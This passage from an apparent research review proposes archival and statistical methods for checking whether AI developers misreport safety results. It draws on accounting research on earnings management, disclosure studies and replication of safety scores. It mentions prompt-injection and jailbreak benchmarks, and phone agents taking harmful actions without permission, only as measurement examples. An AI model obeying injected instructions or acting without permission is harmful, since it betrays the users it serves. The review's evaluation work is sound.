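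The strict rate was more stable. It was 67 percent before that review and 64 percent after it, and in the recoded sample it was 52 and 55 percent with the two newer models, compared with Zhu's 58. It is reasonable to conclude that developers fail to clearly announce about half or more of their material changes. The evidence that they hide weakenings in particular is more tentative. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, but in OpenAI's case the comparison rests on only two strengthenings. Agreement among Claude models shows that they apply the rules consistently, but they could all misread a sentence in the same way. Zhu has released a sample of fifty rows with instructions, so human coders could check for such shared errors with little effort.

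### Scoring documents against a checklist

Most other archival studies of AI developers score a document as it stood on one date. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a supporting quotation and the reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A framework that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so developers could raise their scores considerably by adopting one another's practices.

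As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a documented commitment may not reflect practice. A developer can raise its score by writing down a promise it never keeps, while a developer with an internal audit team gets no credit for it if its documents don't mention the team. A score can also go out of date, since it describes only the version the researchers read. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions but did not calculate a rate, which Zhu later did.

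In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to assess companies' conduct more directly. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight promises to the US government, on subjects such as outside testing and the security of model weights. The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent and Apple 13 percent.

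A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that kept its promise privately gets the same score as one that broke it. Some of the points awarded are also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Companies that made no audio or image models passed the questions about watermarking audio and images, because the promise did not apply to them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

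This study used two human coders, who worked independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 initial scores, or 75.6 percent. If each awarded about half of the points, chance would have produced 50 percent agreement, which would make α roughly 0.51. That is lower than the agreement between Zhu and the two newer Claude models. Human coders would therefore not guarantee reliable codes, though they would be less likely than models from one family to share blind spots.

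The paper also gives two different average scores for protecting model weights, 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7 percent, so the average cannot exceed 5 × 66.7/16, or 20.8 percent, which rules out the higher figure.

Scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index are hard to compare across years. The average fell from 58 to 40.7 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The team had changed the indicators since the previous year and made several harder to meet, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team also added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the average would have been about 49. The share of contacted companies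 that agreed to submit their own reports fell from 74 to 30 percent, and the team gathered the evidence for six companies itself.

Individual items are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model, and in 2025 it did not. A change in the scoring rules cannot explain this omission. The index does not test whether disclosures are correct, so IBM's score of 95 shows that it disclosed a great deal but does not show that its model is safe or its figures are accurate.

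A few checklists deal with safety tests more directly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares model reports with STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria, which included giving example questions and stating what result would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also includes a survey of the companies about whistleblowing, internal use of models and outside testing before release. The survey can fill gaps in the public documents, but the answers, like those documents, are the companies' own statements.

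As a checklist becomes established, companies may satisfy its form without saying more. Kim's *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose* describes a study of more than 15,000 sustainability documents from over 2,100 US companies, covering 1998 to 2023. Reporting spread quickly after 2015, but the average report became less specific, less quantitative and more promotional. Companies that had reported for years also became less specific and less quantitative, so inexperienced reporters do not fully explain the change. Kim suggests that reputational pressure pushes companies to publish reports and adopt standards because outsiders easily notice when they don't, but that outsiders find it harder to agree on what a good report should contain. The same could happen to system cards now that state laws require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

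Researchers can learn more about whether a document is true by comparing it with events that someone else recorded. *Whose Risks Count?* does this by comparing companies' annual reports (10-K filings) with AI incidents. But companies are only required to report material risks, so they may have had legitimate reasons to leave out some incidents. A filing may also mention a risk but describe it badly.

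### Whether companies respond to outside evaluations

Developers sometimes cite outside testing as evidence of their commitment to safety. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines how companies responded to such tests. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about the most advanced models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own frameworks. Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

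For 154 of the 179 findings (86 percent), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Governments did little more, as the researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings and binding action in only one case.

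The 86 percent figure measures how complete the public record is, not how many problems the companies fixed. A company that fixed a weakness without crediting the evaluator would count as not having responded, so the figure would be the same even if companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems. They may have good reasons to stay silent, such as to avoid drawing attackers to older versions of a model. The documented responses could also be less effective than the companies claimed. Evaluators could settle some of this uncertainty by repeating their original tests on later models.

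The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for response and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as drugs, energy and transport. Requiring companies to answer each significant finding would make the public record far easier to study, even if a company said only that it disagreed. Somebody would still have to test a fix to learn whether it worked.

### Comparing talk with walk

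Finance and accounting researchers have tested more directly whether companies do what they say. They study AI washing, in which a company exaggerates its investment in AI, by comparing its statements ("talk") with a separate record of its behaviour ("walk"). To measure talk, Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, used language models to find plans for in-house AI development in earnings calls, where managers discuss results with investors. Li measured walk by using employees' résumés to count staff who worked on developing AI. The data covered 721 listed US companies outside the technology sector between 2016 and 2024.

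Companies that talked more about AI also hired more AI staff, but mainly because large, well-funded companies do more of both. Li therefore compared each company with itself over time, and found that companies that talked about AI more than usual did not then hire more AI staff than usual. Li also found 246 cases in which a company announced AI plans and then hired no AI staff for two years. To check the measures, Li tested whether talk and hiring predicted later AI patents, and only hiring predicted them.

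Companies that announced plans but did not hire for them were not necessarily lying, since managers may have changed their minds or used contractors whose résumés were not in the data. But companies did have a reason to exaggerate. Li found that an increase of one standard deviation in AI talk raised a company's share price by about 0.2 percent over three days, although the gain reversed within a year. Companies talked about AI much more when they were about to sell new shares, and the price response to that talk was then about seven times as large. Researchers could check whether AI developers similarly make more safety claims before raising money.

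In *Does technological peer pressure distort the informativeness of corporate AI investment disclosure?*, Ju (2026) ranks companies from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest, by how much AI investment they disclose and again by how much they invest in AI, estimated from their AI-skilled employees. Ju then subtracts the second rank from the first, so a company with a 9 for disclosure and a 4 for investment scores +5. *Caught up in the AI rat race*, which uses the same measure, calls a positive gap AI washing and a negative one AI hushing, in which a company understates its investment, perhaps to keep secrets from competitors. Ju finds that companies overstate more when they face strong technological competition and less when they have valuable secrets to protect. This fits the models in which disclosure can hurt the company.

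Because the score depends on ranks, it cannot detect exaggeration by a whole industry. If every company doubled its claims without hiring anyone, no rank would change. The method also sorts companies into ten groups, and there are too few leading AI developers to fill them.

The San Francisco Fed's *AI Hype or Reality?* compares what companies say about AI on earnings calls with the investment they report in their 10-K filings. Auditors check the financial statements in those filings, so the totals are more reliable than résumés, but companies seldom separate AI spending from other investment. Wen and Guo's *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) measures AI washing in China with several kinds of data.

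### What could serve as the record of safety work

Nobody has yet applied this design to AI developers' safety claims. A researcher could collect the developers' statements fairly easily from blog posts, system cards and interviews. Evidence of what the developers do is harder to collect, because each possible record of safety work leaves out something important.

| Possible record | Where to find it | Why it may mislead |
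|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Résumés and job advertisements | Engineers may do safety work under other titles, and a company can rename existing jobs |
| Computing power for safety | Developers' own disclosures | One training run can make a model both safer and more useful, so the split is arbitrary |
| Safety research papers | Journals and company websites | Companies may publish for prestige and keep their most useful methods private |
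| Outside tests before release | System cards and evaluators' reports | The number of tests does not show how much access testers had or whether the company acted on the results |
| Rewards paid for reported flaws | Companies' bounty programmes | Large payments may mean that the model has many flaws or that the company searches hard for them |
| Incidents | Databases and news reports | Popular products have more incidents, and companies with good monitoring find more of them |

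The first two would be closest to Li's and Ju's measures. The transparency index already includes questions about how companies organise their staff and divide computing power among teams, but a company that exaggerates its safety work could exaggerate its answers too. Résumés are more independent because employees write them for other purposes. They would also show when safety staff left, which a company is unlikely to advertise.

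All of the records except incidents measure effort or activity more than results. A developer could hire a hundred safety researchers and still release a model that often helps with harmful requests, while a small team might find one very effective safeguard. Li could show that AI hiring was a meaningful measure because it predicted patents. A researcher could similarly check whether safety staff or spending predicts how well a company's models do in outside tests, but with so few developers, this would require many years of data.

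The design also suits only some claims. Résumés can show whether a company doubled its safety team as announced, but if the company reports that a model refused 95 percent of harmful requests, only the model's recorded answers from that test could confirm the figure.

### Searching for tests that disappear

Comparing old system cards with newer ones could provide evidence about selective disclosure, because it would show which tests a developer has stopped publishing. *Silent Revision* contains an example from a safety framework. In December 2025, xAI's framework required a model to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK before release. In the June 2026 version, xAI replaced this requirement with general language about acceptable risk and published no explanation. The change alone does not show that any model had failed the test.

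The proposed study would look for a pattern across many such gaps. A researcher would first list every safety test in each of a developer's system cards, with its name, version, settings and score. For each test, one coder would record whether the latest result was worse than the previous model's by more than the margin of error. A second coder, who had not seen the scores, would record whether the test appeared in the next card. If the developer tends to drop embarrassing tests, more of them should disappear after poor results. An invented example shows the comparison:

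| Latest published result | Tests | Missing from the next card | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than the previous model's | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| The same or better | 40 | 6 | 15% |

If a test's result had nothing to do with whether it disappeared, there would be only a 3.5 percent chance that eight or more of the 14 missing tests came from the first row. That calculation assumes the developer decided on each test separately, but a developer may cut a whole chapter from its card, removing ten tests with one decision. The researcher should therefore also check whether the pattern recurs across many cards and developers.

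Developers also retire tests for innocent reasons, and this can look like concealment. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a high score is the bad result. Once a model answers nearly every question on a biology test correctly, the test is saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between stronger models or rule out danger. The developer then has a good reason to stop using it, immediately after its most alarming result. Suppose five of the eight tests that disappeared from the first row were saturated. Without those five, three of 15 tests disappeared after poor results, or 20 percent, which is close to the 15 percent in the second row. A grading fault can produce the same pattern if it causes both the poor score and the decision to drop the test.

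Saturation can also hide concealment. On a test of refusals, a score close to 100 percent is good, and developers may drop the test because every recent model passes. If all six missing tests in the second row were dropped for this reason, none of the other 34 disappeared, and the 40 percent in the first row would look much more suspicious. A researcher who ignored saturation could therefore overestimate or underestimate concealment, depending on the mix of tests.

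A few checks would help separate these explanations. When a test is saturated, most developers should stop using it at about the same time, whereas a developer hiding a result may be the only one to drop it. Developers could also announce in advance when they will retire a test, for example after three models in a row score above 99 percent. An explanation given only after a bad result deserves less weight. Researchers should also look for tests that continue under a new name or as part of a larger test, so that they don't count them as missing.

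A developer that withholds a result does so because of the new model's score, which the researcher cannot see. The last published score is only a rough guide to the new one, and a developer that published a poor result last time has already shown some candour. If the missing test is public, an outsider could run it on the new model. If the outsider could reproduce the developer's settings, consistently worse results on the missing tests than on comparable tests that stayed in the card would be much stronger evidence of selective disclosure.

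Even this version could examine only tests that had appeared in a card at least once, because researchers can't tell that a test is missing if the developer has never published it.

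## Statistical tests for manipulated figures

Archival researchers can also look for signs of manipulation in the published figures. Some tests compare a figure with the value expected from the company's circumstances. Others look at how often companies report each value, or check whether the figures are arithmetically possible. An outsider can run all of these tests without seeing the underlying results, but most need many comparable figures.

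### Accruals that the business does not explain

A manager can raise this year's profit without moving any cash by adjusting accruals, for instance by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay. Honest companies have accruals too, so a researcher must first estimate how large they should be. In 1991 Jennifer Jones proposed predicting them from changes in revenue, because growing companies have more unpaid bills from customers, and from property and equipment, which lose value each year. The textbook chapter *Earnings management* sets out the model:

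*NDA* = *α*₁(1/*A*) + *α*₂Δ*REV* + *α*₃*PPE*.

*NDA* is the normal, or non-discretionary, level of accruals, and *A* is the company's total assets at the start of the year. Δ*REV* is the change in revenue, and *PPE* is the original cost of property and equipment. The researcher divides accruals, Δ*REV* and *PPE* by *A* to make companies of different sizes comparable, and estimates the three coefficients from the company's other years. The residual, which is actual accruals minus predicted ones, is the part suspected of being manipulated.

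A manager who invents credit sales raises both revenue and accruals, so the Jones model predicts higher accruals and misses some of the manipulation. The modified Jones model corrects for this by subtracting the increase in customers' unpaid bills from the change in revenue (Δ*REV*).

In *Detecting Earnings Management*, Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney (1995) added known amounts of manipulation to real accounts to test how often such models would detect it. The models had little power to detect manipulation of a plausible size, between 1 and 5 percent of assets. The textbook chapter repeats the experiment on 1,000 companies, using one randomly chosen year for each. When the manipulation was smaller than 10 percent of assets, the models generally missed it well over half the time.

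In 1993 the contact-lens maker Bausch & Lomb overstated its net income by at least $17.6 million, or 11 percent, partly by booking sales to distributors that had the right to return the lenses. The overstatement was about 0.7 percent of the company's assets. An overstatement of that size would be hard to detect with the Jones model, because in the chapter's experiment the model's estimate for a typical company had a standard error of 7 percent of assets, ten times as large.

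The models also raise too many false alarms. In years without added manipulation, a test that should have flagged 5 percent of companies flagged 8 to 9 percent. Dechow and colleagues found too many false alarms among companies with unusually good or bad years, whose honest accruals are also unusual.

Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025), in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*, recount Ray Ball's broader objection from 2013 that auditors have better information than academics and good reasons to look for misreporting, yet apparently do not find the distortions that academics infer from public data. Gerakos and colleagues use a different method to look for manipulation, based on the fact that it must reverse. If a manager understates bad debts by $10 this year, the company has to book the missing $10 next year, and accruals fall. If the manager cuts useful advertising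 instead, the company loses sales later, and the reversal shows up in cash.

They applied this to companies that reported a small rise in annual profit without sales growth. In the best fit, 65 percent of the manipulation came from accruals and 35 percent from real business decisions. Among companies that just met analysts' quarterly forecasts, they found only accrual manipulation. This is plausible because managers have little time to change operations in the last weeks of a quarter. The percentages depend on their model's assumptions about how earnings would have behaved without manipulation.

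This method has no counterpart for safety scores, since an inflated refusal rate need never reverse.

### Predicting a safety score from capability

The Jones model's basic idea is easier to adapt. A researcher could predict an AI model's safety score from its general capability,

safety score = *a* + *b* × capability + residual,

and look more closely at models with large positive residuals. These models score better than others of similar ability, which could be the result of real safety work, training for the test or a false figure. No published study seems to have used such residuals to look for misreporting, but several have measured the relationship between safety scores and capability.

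*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether popular safety tests measure anything besides capability. If they don't, a developer can train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety. The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests and used the weighted combination that varied most across the models as a capability score. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety score. The correlation is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

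| Test (higher scores are safer) | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| TAP | It resists jailbreaks written by another AI | −0.43 |
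| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Around half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability, and a test's name was a poor guide to which ones did. The Brier score and the root-mean-square calibration error are both common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but the first had a correlation with accuracy of 0.96 and the second 0.20. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety test report its correlation with capability.

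Later studies have mostly found weak relationships between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency towards dangerous actions, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general capability. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. These results are compatible with *Safetywashing*, because the newer tests examine what models do more than what they know, and Ren and colleagues also found that scores on tests of behaviour did not rise with capability. But they make the proposed method less useful. If capability hardly predicts a safety score, subtracting the prediction removes little of the variation among honest scores, and a false figure can go unnoticed in what remains.

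In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by running safety tests on up to 41 models from 12 organisations and adjusting the results for two tests of knowledge, MMLU and GPQA. Models of similar capability still had very different safety scores, and much of the difference was associated with which organisation made them. Developers could not have misreported these scores, because Wang and colleagues ran the tests themselves. The same pattern in system cards would therefore be no reason to suspect the developers whose scores are highest after the adjustment.

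Their jailbreak scores had a standard deviation of 28.5 points across models and a rank correlation of 0.34 with capability. If the linear correlation were also 0.34, adjusting for capability would leave a standard deviation of about 27 points. If the residuals were also normally distributed, a test that flags 5 percent of honest scores would flag a score that a developer had inflated by 10 points only about 10 percent of the time.

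The adjustment can also give an incapable agent credit for safety. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI agents that operate a phone, at moments when the next tap could do harm, such as paying for a subscription without permission. AutoGLM 9B, the weakest agent, avoided the unsafe action in 90.5 percent of cases, but this included 71.5 percent in which it did nothing useful and only 19.0 percent in which it chose the safe action. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, avoided the unsafe action in 89.6 percent of cases and chose the safe one in 62.0 percent. Agents of middling ability were often the most harmful, since they could act but chose badly. A straight line fitted to the eight agents' avoidance rates is therefore almost flat, at about 79 percent, and gives AutoGLM and Gemini nearly the same residual, 12 and 11 points. The researcher would need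 to score safe choices separately from failures to act, as Tang and colleagues do.

Small samples make these problems worse. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5. Even with all 18, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or stronger.

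A few dozen system cards would give a researcher less usable data than one might expect from these numbers. The researcher could measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and which *Frontier Lag* uses to rank models. Safety is harder to measure, because developers change their tests so often that few scores are comparable. Suppose one developer has published comparable safety scores for six models, each one step more capable than the last, and the researcher fits a line to them to predict the seventh score. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag the new score only if it exceeded the prediction by 2.9 times the usual scatter around the line, compared with 1.6 times with unlimited data. If that scatter is about 2 points and the prediction is 95 percent, the test would flag only scores above 100.8 percent, which are impossible.

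### Results bunched beside a threshold

A second family of tests relies on managers caring about particular values. *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (Burgstahler and Dichev, 1997) found unusually few companies with small losses or small falls in earnings, and unusually many with small profits or small rises. The paper's test sorts companies into narrow intervals and compares the number in each with the average of its two neighbours. For example, if the neighbouring intervals hold 80 and 120 companies, a smooth distribution would put about 100 in between, give or take 12. A count of 60 would be very unlikely by chance.

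Managers can avoid reporting a loss without false accounting. In *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, Roychowdhury found signs that companies with small profits had done so by changing how they ran the business.

Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, argued that researchers' choices could explain the gap just below zero. Researchers usually divide earnings by a measure of company size, such as market value, and investors value loss-making companies differently. Suppose one company loses 1 cent per share and its shares cost $1, while another earns 1 cent per share and its shares cost $10. Both results are 1 cent from zero, but dividing by share price turns the loss into 1 percent and the profit into 0.1 percent. If many small losses move away from zero in this way, they leave a gap. Sample selection can also create a gap if databases leave out more companies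 with small losses than with small profits. Durtschi and Easton (2009), in a later paper with the same main title, offered three further sets of evidence.

Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that the critics had shown only that the gap disappears under a different design. The critics used undivided earnings and the same interval width for companies of every size. A large company can shift its earnings by far more dollars than a small one, so no single width suits both. The design also gave most weight to the smallest companies, whose median market value in Burgstahler and Chuk's data was $7.5 million, compared with almost $2 billion for the largest quarter of companies. When Burgstahler and Chuk made the intervals proportional to company size, the gap was statistically significant in the three larger quarters and inconclusive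 in the smallest. *The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling* also rejects the critics' explanation, using matched pairs of companies to avoid the selection problem.

Changes in the gap over time provide separate evidence. In *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015) found that the gap vanished soon after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 tightened US rules on auditing and financial reporting, and that it had not returned. Dividing by company size did not become less common in 2002, so it is hard to see how it could have caused both the gap and its disappearance. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) finds that the gap persisted in quarterly earnings, which companies may publish without an audit. Both results suggest manipulation that audits can prevent, although Chardonnens,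 Fiechter and Wallmeier (2022), in *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity*, consider the end of the dotcom boom and a gradual decline as rival explanations. Even Burgstahler and Chuk do not think the gap can identify which companies manipulated their earnings. A gap can also appear when every manager is honest, as Hemmer and Labro (2019) show with a model in *Management by the Numbers*.

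For AI, the counterpart would be a cluster of results just below a danger threshold, such as the 50 percent dishonesty rate that xAI's framework once set as a limit for release. Sample selection is a far more serious problem here than in accounting. A developer that follows its framework does not release a model that scores above the limit, so the result may never appear in a system card, and honest compliance would also leave a gap above the threshold.

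The researcher would have to compare results just below the threshold with those further down. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent and honest scores are equally likely to fall between 46 and 48 percent or between 48 and 50. If five models scored between 46 and 50, the probability that all five would be in the upper half by chance is 1 in 32. But an honest developer might keep retraining a model until it passed and then stop, which would also put its score just below the threshold. To distinguish this from manipulation, the researcher would need the dates and results of the earlier attempts. Few frameworks state a numerical threshold, so even five such scores would be hard to find.

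### First digits and last digits

Many financial amounts begin with a 1 and few begin with a 9. According to Benford's law, the share that begins with the digit *d* is

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*),

which is 30.1 percent for 1 and 4.6 percent for 9. The reason is easiest to see in a growing company. Its sales have to double to get from $1 million to $2 million, but need to rise only 11 percent to get from $9 million to $10 million, so they spend much longer beginning with a 1. People who make up numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly.

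Amiram, Bozanic and Rouen (2015), in *Financial statement errors*, measured how far the numbers in companies' accounts depart from Benford's law. Corrected accounts fitted the law better than the misstated originals, and larger departures helped predict which companies the US securities regulator would later accuse of misstatement. But the test misses some manipulation, because raising every figure by 10 percent would leave the pattern almost unchanged. It also flags some honest accounts, such as those of a shop that sells everything for $9.

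Benford's law applies to amounts that range over several orders of magnitude, such as from hundreds of dollars to millions. Percentages span too narrow a range, and safety scores often cluster near the top of it. The four harmless response rates of Anthropic's models given earlier (94.67, 99.53, 96.34 and 98.76 percent) all begin with a 9. Under Benford's law, the chance of that is about 1 in 230,000. Yet nothing is wrong with the figures, which are high because models refuse most harmful requests.

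Last digits are more promising because they should be spread almost evenly when a score can take many values. But on a test of 200 questions, every percentage score given to one decimal place ends in 0 or 5. A researcher therefore has to know the number of questions before judging the digits, and that number also allows a more direct check.

### Scores that no set of answers could produce

Suppose a developer reports that its model passed 97.5 percent of 150 equally weighted pass-or-fail questions. Passing 146 questions gives 97.3 percent and passing 147 gives 98.0, so no number of passes gives 97.5. The score, the number of questions or the description of the test must be wrong.

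Checking whether reported figures are arithmetically possible is similar to an auditor re-adding a column of figures, but the best evidence for this check comes from psychology. In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers (2017) checked whether the averages in published articles were possible given the number of participants. Of the 71 articles they could test, 36 contained at least one average that seemed impossible. They obtained the data for nine articles and found at least one reporting error in each.

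The check works best on small tests. With 150 questions, only 151 of the 1,001 one-decimal scores from 0.0 to 100.0 are possible, so it would catch about 85 percent of figures chosen at random. With 1,000 questions or more, every one-decimal score is possible and the check catches nothing. Reporting a second decimal place makes the check useful on larger tests. If Anthropic graded about 3,600 answers for Claude Fable 5.1, as its error margin may imply, only about 36 percent of two-decimal scores were possible. But nobody can check the 94.67 percent figure without knowing the exact number of answers, so developers have a good reason to publish that number.

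Wang and colleagues report enough detail to check one test fully. They ran InjecAgent, which measures whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in its data, on 300 items. Claude 3 Haiku gave 238 valid answers and resisted the attack in 76.9 percent of them, so it must have resisted 183 attacks. If the 62 invalid answers count as failures, the score should be 183/300, or 61.0 percent. If they count as successes, it should be 245/300, or 81.7 percent. Both scores match the published figures, as do those calculated the same way for the other 21 models.

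A score that looks impossible can have an innocent explanation. If the developer ran the 150 questions four times, 585 passes out of 600 would give exactly 97.5 percent. It may also have awarded partial credit, or dropped 28 faulty questions without saying so, in which case 119 passes out of 122 would round to 97.5 percent. The right response is to ask the developer how it calculated the score. The test would not catch a developer that changed 146 passes to 147 and reported 98.0 percent, because that score is possible with 150 questions.

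A reader can also calculate what a useless model would score. R-Judge asks models to label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 301 of its 571 records are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction *π* of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2*π*/(1 + *π*), which is 0.69 for R-Judge. Wang and colleagues found that this score beat five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A developer could therefore truthfully report an F1 of 0.69 for a model that cannot tell safe records from unsafe ones.

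### How much misreporting goes undetected

All these tests look for particular suspect figures, whereas Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, estimated how much corporate fraud goes undetected. They used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited the energy company Enron. Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to look for problems that Andersen had missed. Investors and journalists also examined these companies closely.

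Suppose Andersen's clients had been committing fraud at the same rate as other companies, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. Then

share of fraud normally caught = (share of other companies caught) / (share of Andersen's former clients caught).

For instance, if 3 percent of other companies and 9 percent of Andersen's former clients were caught, people would normally catch a third of frauds. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the share normally caught would be lower, so the method gives a minimum for undetected fraud. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about a third of frauds are normally caught and that 10 percent of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95 percent interval from 7 to 14 percent. If they are right, Ball's objection is less convincing, because auditors' failure to find manipulation is weaker evidence that there is none. But their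 estimate of fraud would be too high if Andersen's clients had always been more dishonest than other companies.

A comparable shock for AI would suddenly expose some developers' old claims to scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their honesty. The closest equivalent would be the disgrace of a testing contractor that several developers had used. If those developers all had to repeat their tests, a researcher could compare the errors they found with those found at developers that had used other contractors. Discovering a fault in a popular grading program would be less useful, because it would mostly reveal honest mistakes.

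The Illinois audits that begin in 2028 will also bring new scrutiny, but to all the large developers at once, so there will be no similar group to compare them with. A researcher could instead compare claims about catastrophic risk, which the auditors may check, with claims about ordinary safety metrics, which they probably won't. But the two kinds of claim might have had different error rates before the audits began. The numbers would also be small. If auditors found 9 errors in 100 claims and outsiders found 3 in another 100, a difference at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, even if claims in both groups were equally likely to have an error exposed.

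## Comparing published figures with outside measurements

The most direct way to check a published safety figure is to measure it again. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave 10 harmful answers to 1,000 harmful requests, and an outside tester gets 15 harmful answers to 500. The failure rates are 1 percent and 3 percent. If the true rate were the same in both tests, the best estimate of it would be 25/1,500, or 1.67 percent, and the standard error of the difference would be

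√(0.0167 × 0.9833 × (1/1,000 + 1/500)) = 0.0070.

The observed difference of 0.02 is about 2.9 standard errors (*z* ≈ 2.9). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4 times in 1,000, so the two tests very probably had different failure rates. The calculation does not show why they differed.

The *z*-test also assumes that all 1,500 answers were independent. If both testers asked the model each question five times, a model that fails a question once will often fail it again. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the variance triples and *z* falls to 1.6. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

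### What has to stay the same

A gap between a published figure and an outside measurement is evidence of misreporting only if both testers used the same model version, questions, settings, safeguards and grader. For example, if the two figures were 1 and 3 percent, a mismatch in any of these could explain the whole difference.

| What to hold fixed | What both testers should state | A mismatch that would explain the gap |
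|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact snapshot and the date of the test | Further training after the developer's test raised the failure rate to 3 percent |
| Questions | The wording, languages and mix of topics | The model fails 5 percent of drug questions and 0.5 percent of others, and drug questions make up 11 percent of the developer's set and 56 percent of the outsider's |
| Settings | The system prompt, randomness, length limit, tools and number of attempts | The outsider tries each question three times and counts any harmful answer as a failure |
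| Safeguards | Which filters were on | The developer left on a filter that blocks two of every three harmful answers |
| Grader | Its version, instructions and cut-off | The outsider's grader wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless answers |

The grader is easy to overlook because it is often another language model, which its owner may update. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends recording the grader's version and prompts, and checking its verdicts against labels that people assigned independently. If someone replaces the underlying model, the earlier checks no longer apply. Matching totals don't show that two graders agree, since each could flag 15 of 500 answers with only five in common.

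The testers can find the cause of a gap by changing one thing at a time. The easiest first step is to run the developer's grader on the outsider's 500 saved answers. If it flags five, the failure rates match and the difference between graders explains the gap. If it still flags 15, the outsider can put the developer's questions to the same model, and then switch the settings and safeguards. Asking for the developer's records would be justified only if the gap remains after all these changes and is too large to be due to chance.

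### How often reports omit the settings

Outsiders often cannot hold the settings fixed because nobody has published them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 tests, and checks whether each result came with the minimum information needed to run the test again. For most tests, that minimum was only two settings, the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary at random. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5 percent of the 50,461 combinations of model, test and metric. For tests of agents, the minimum also included the plan and the limits on the agent's work, and every result lacked both.

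For 180 pairs of model and test that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6 percent of the basic settings, while developers supplied none.

Second measurements are also rare, since 98.2 percent of the pairs had results from only one party. How often the other results conflict depends on which are counted. Results differed by more than the project's 5 percent threshold in 7.2 percent of the pairs with more than one party, but in 94 (51.9 percent) of 181 groups in which different organisations had reported the same metric for the same model.

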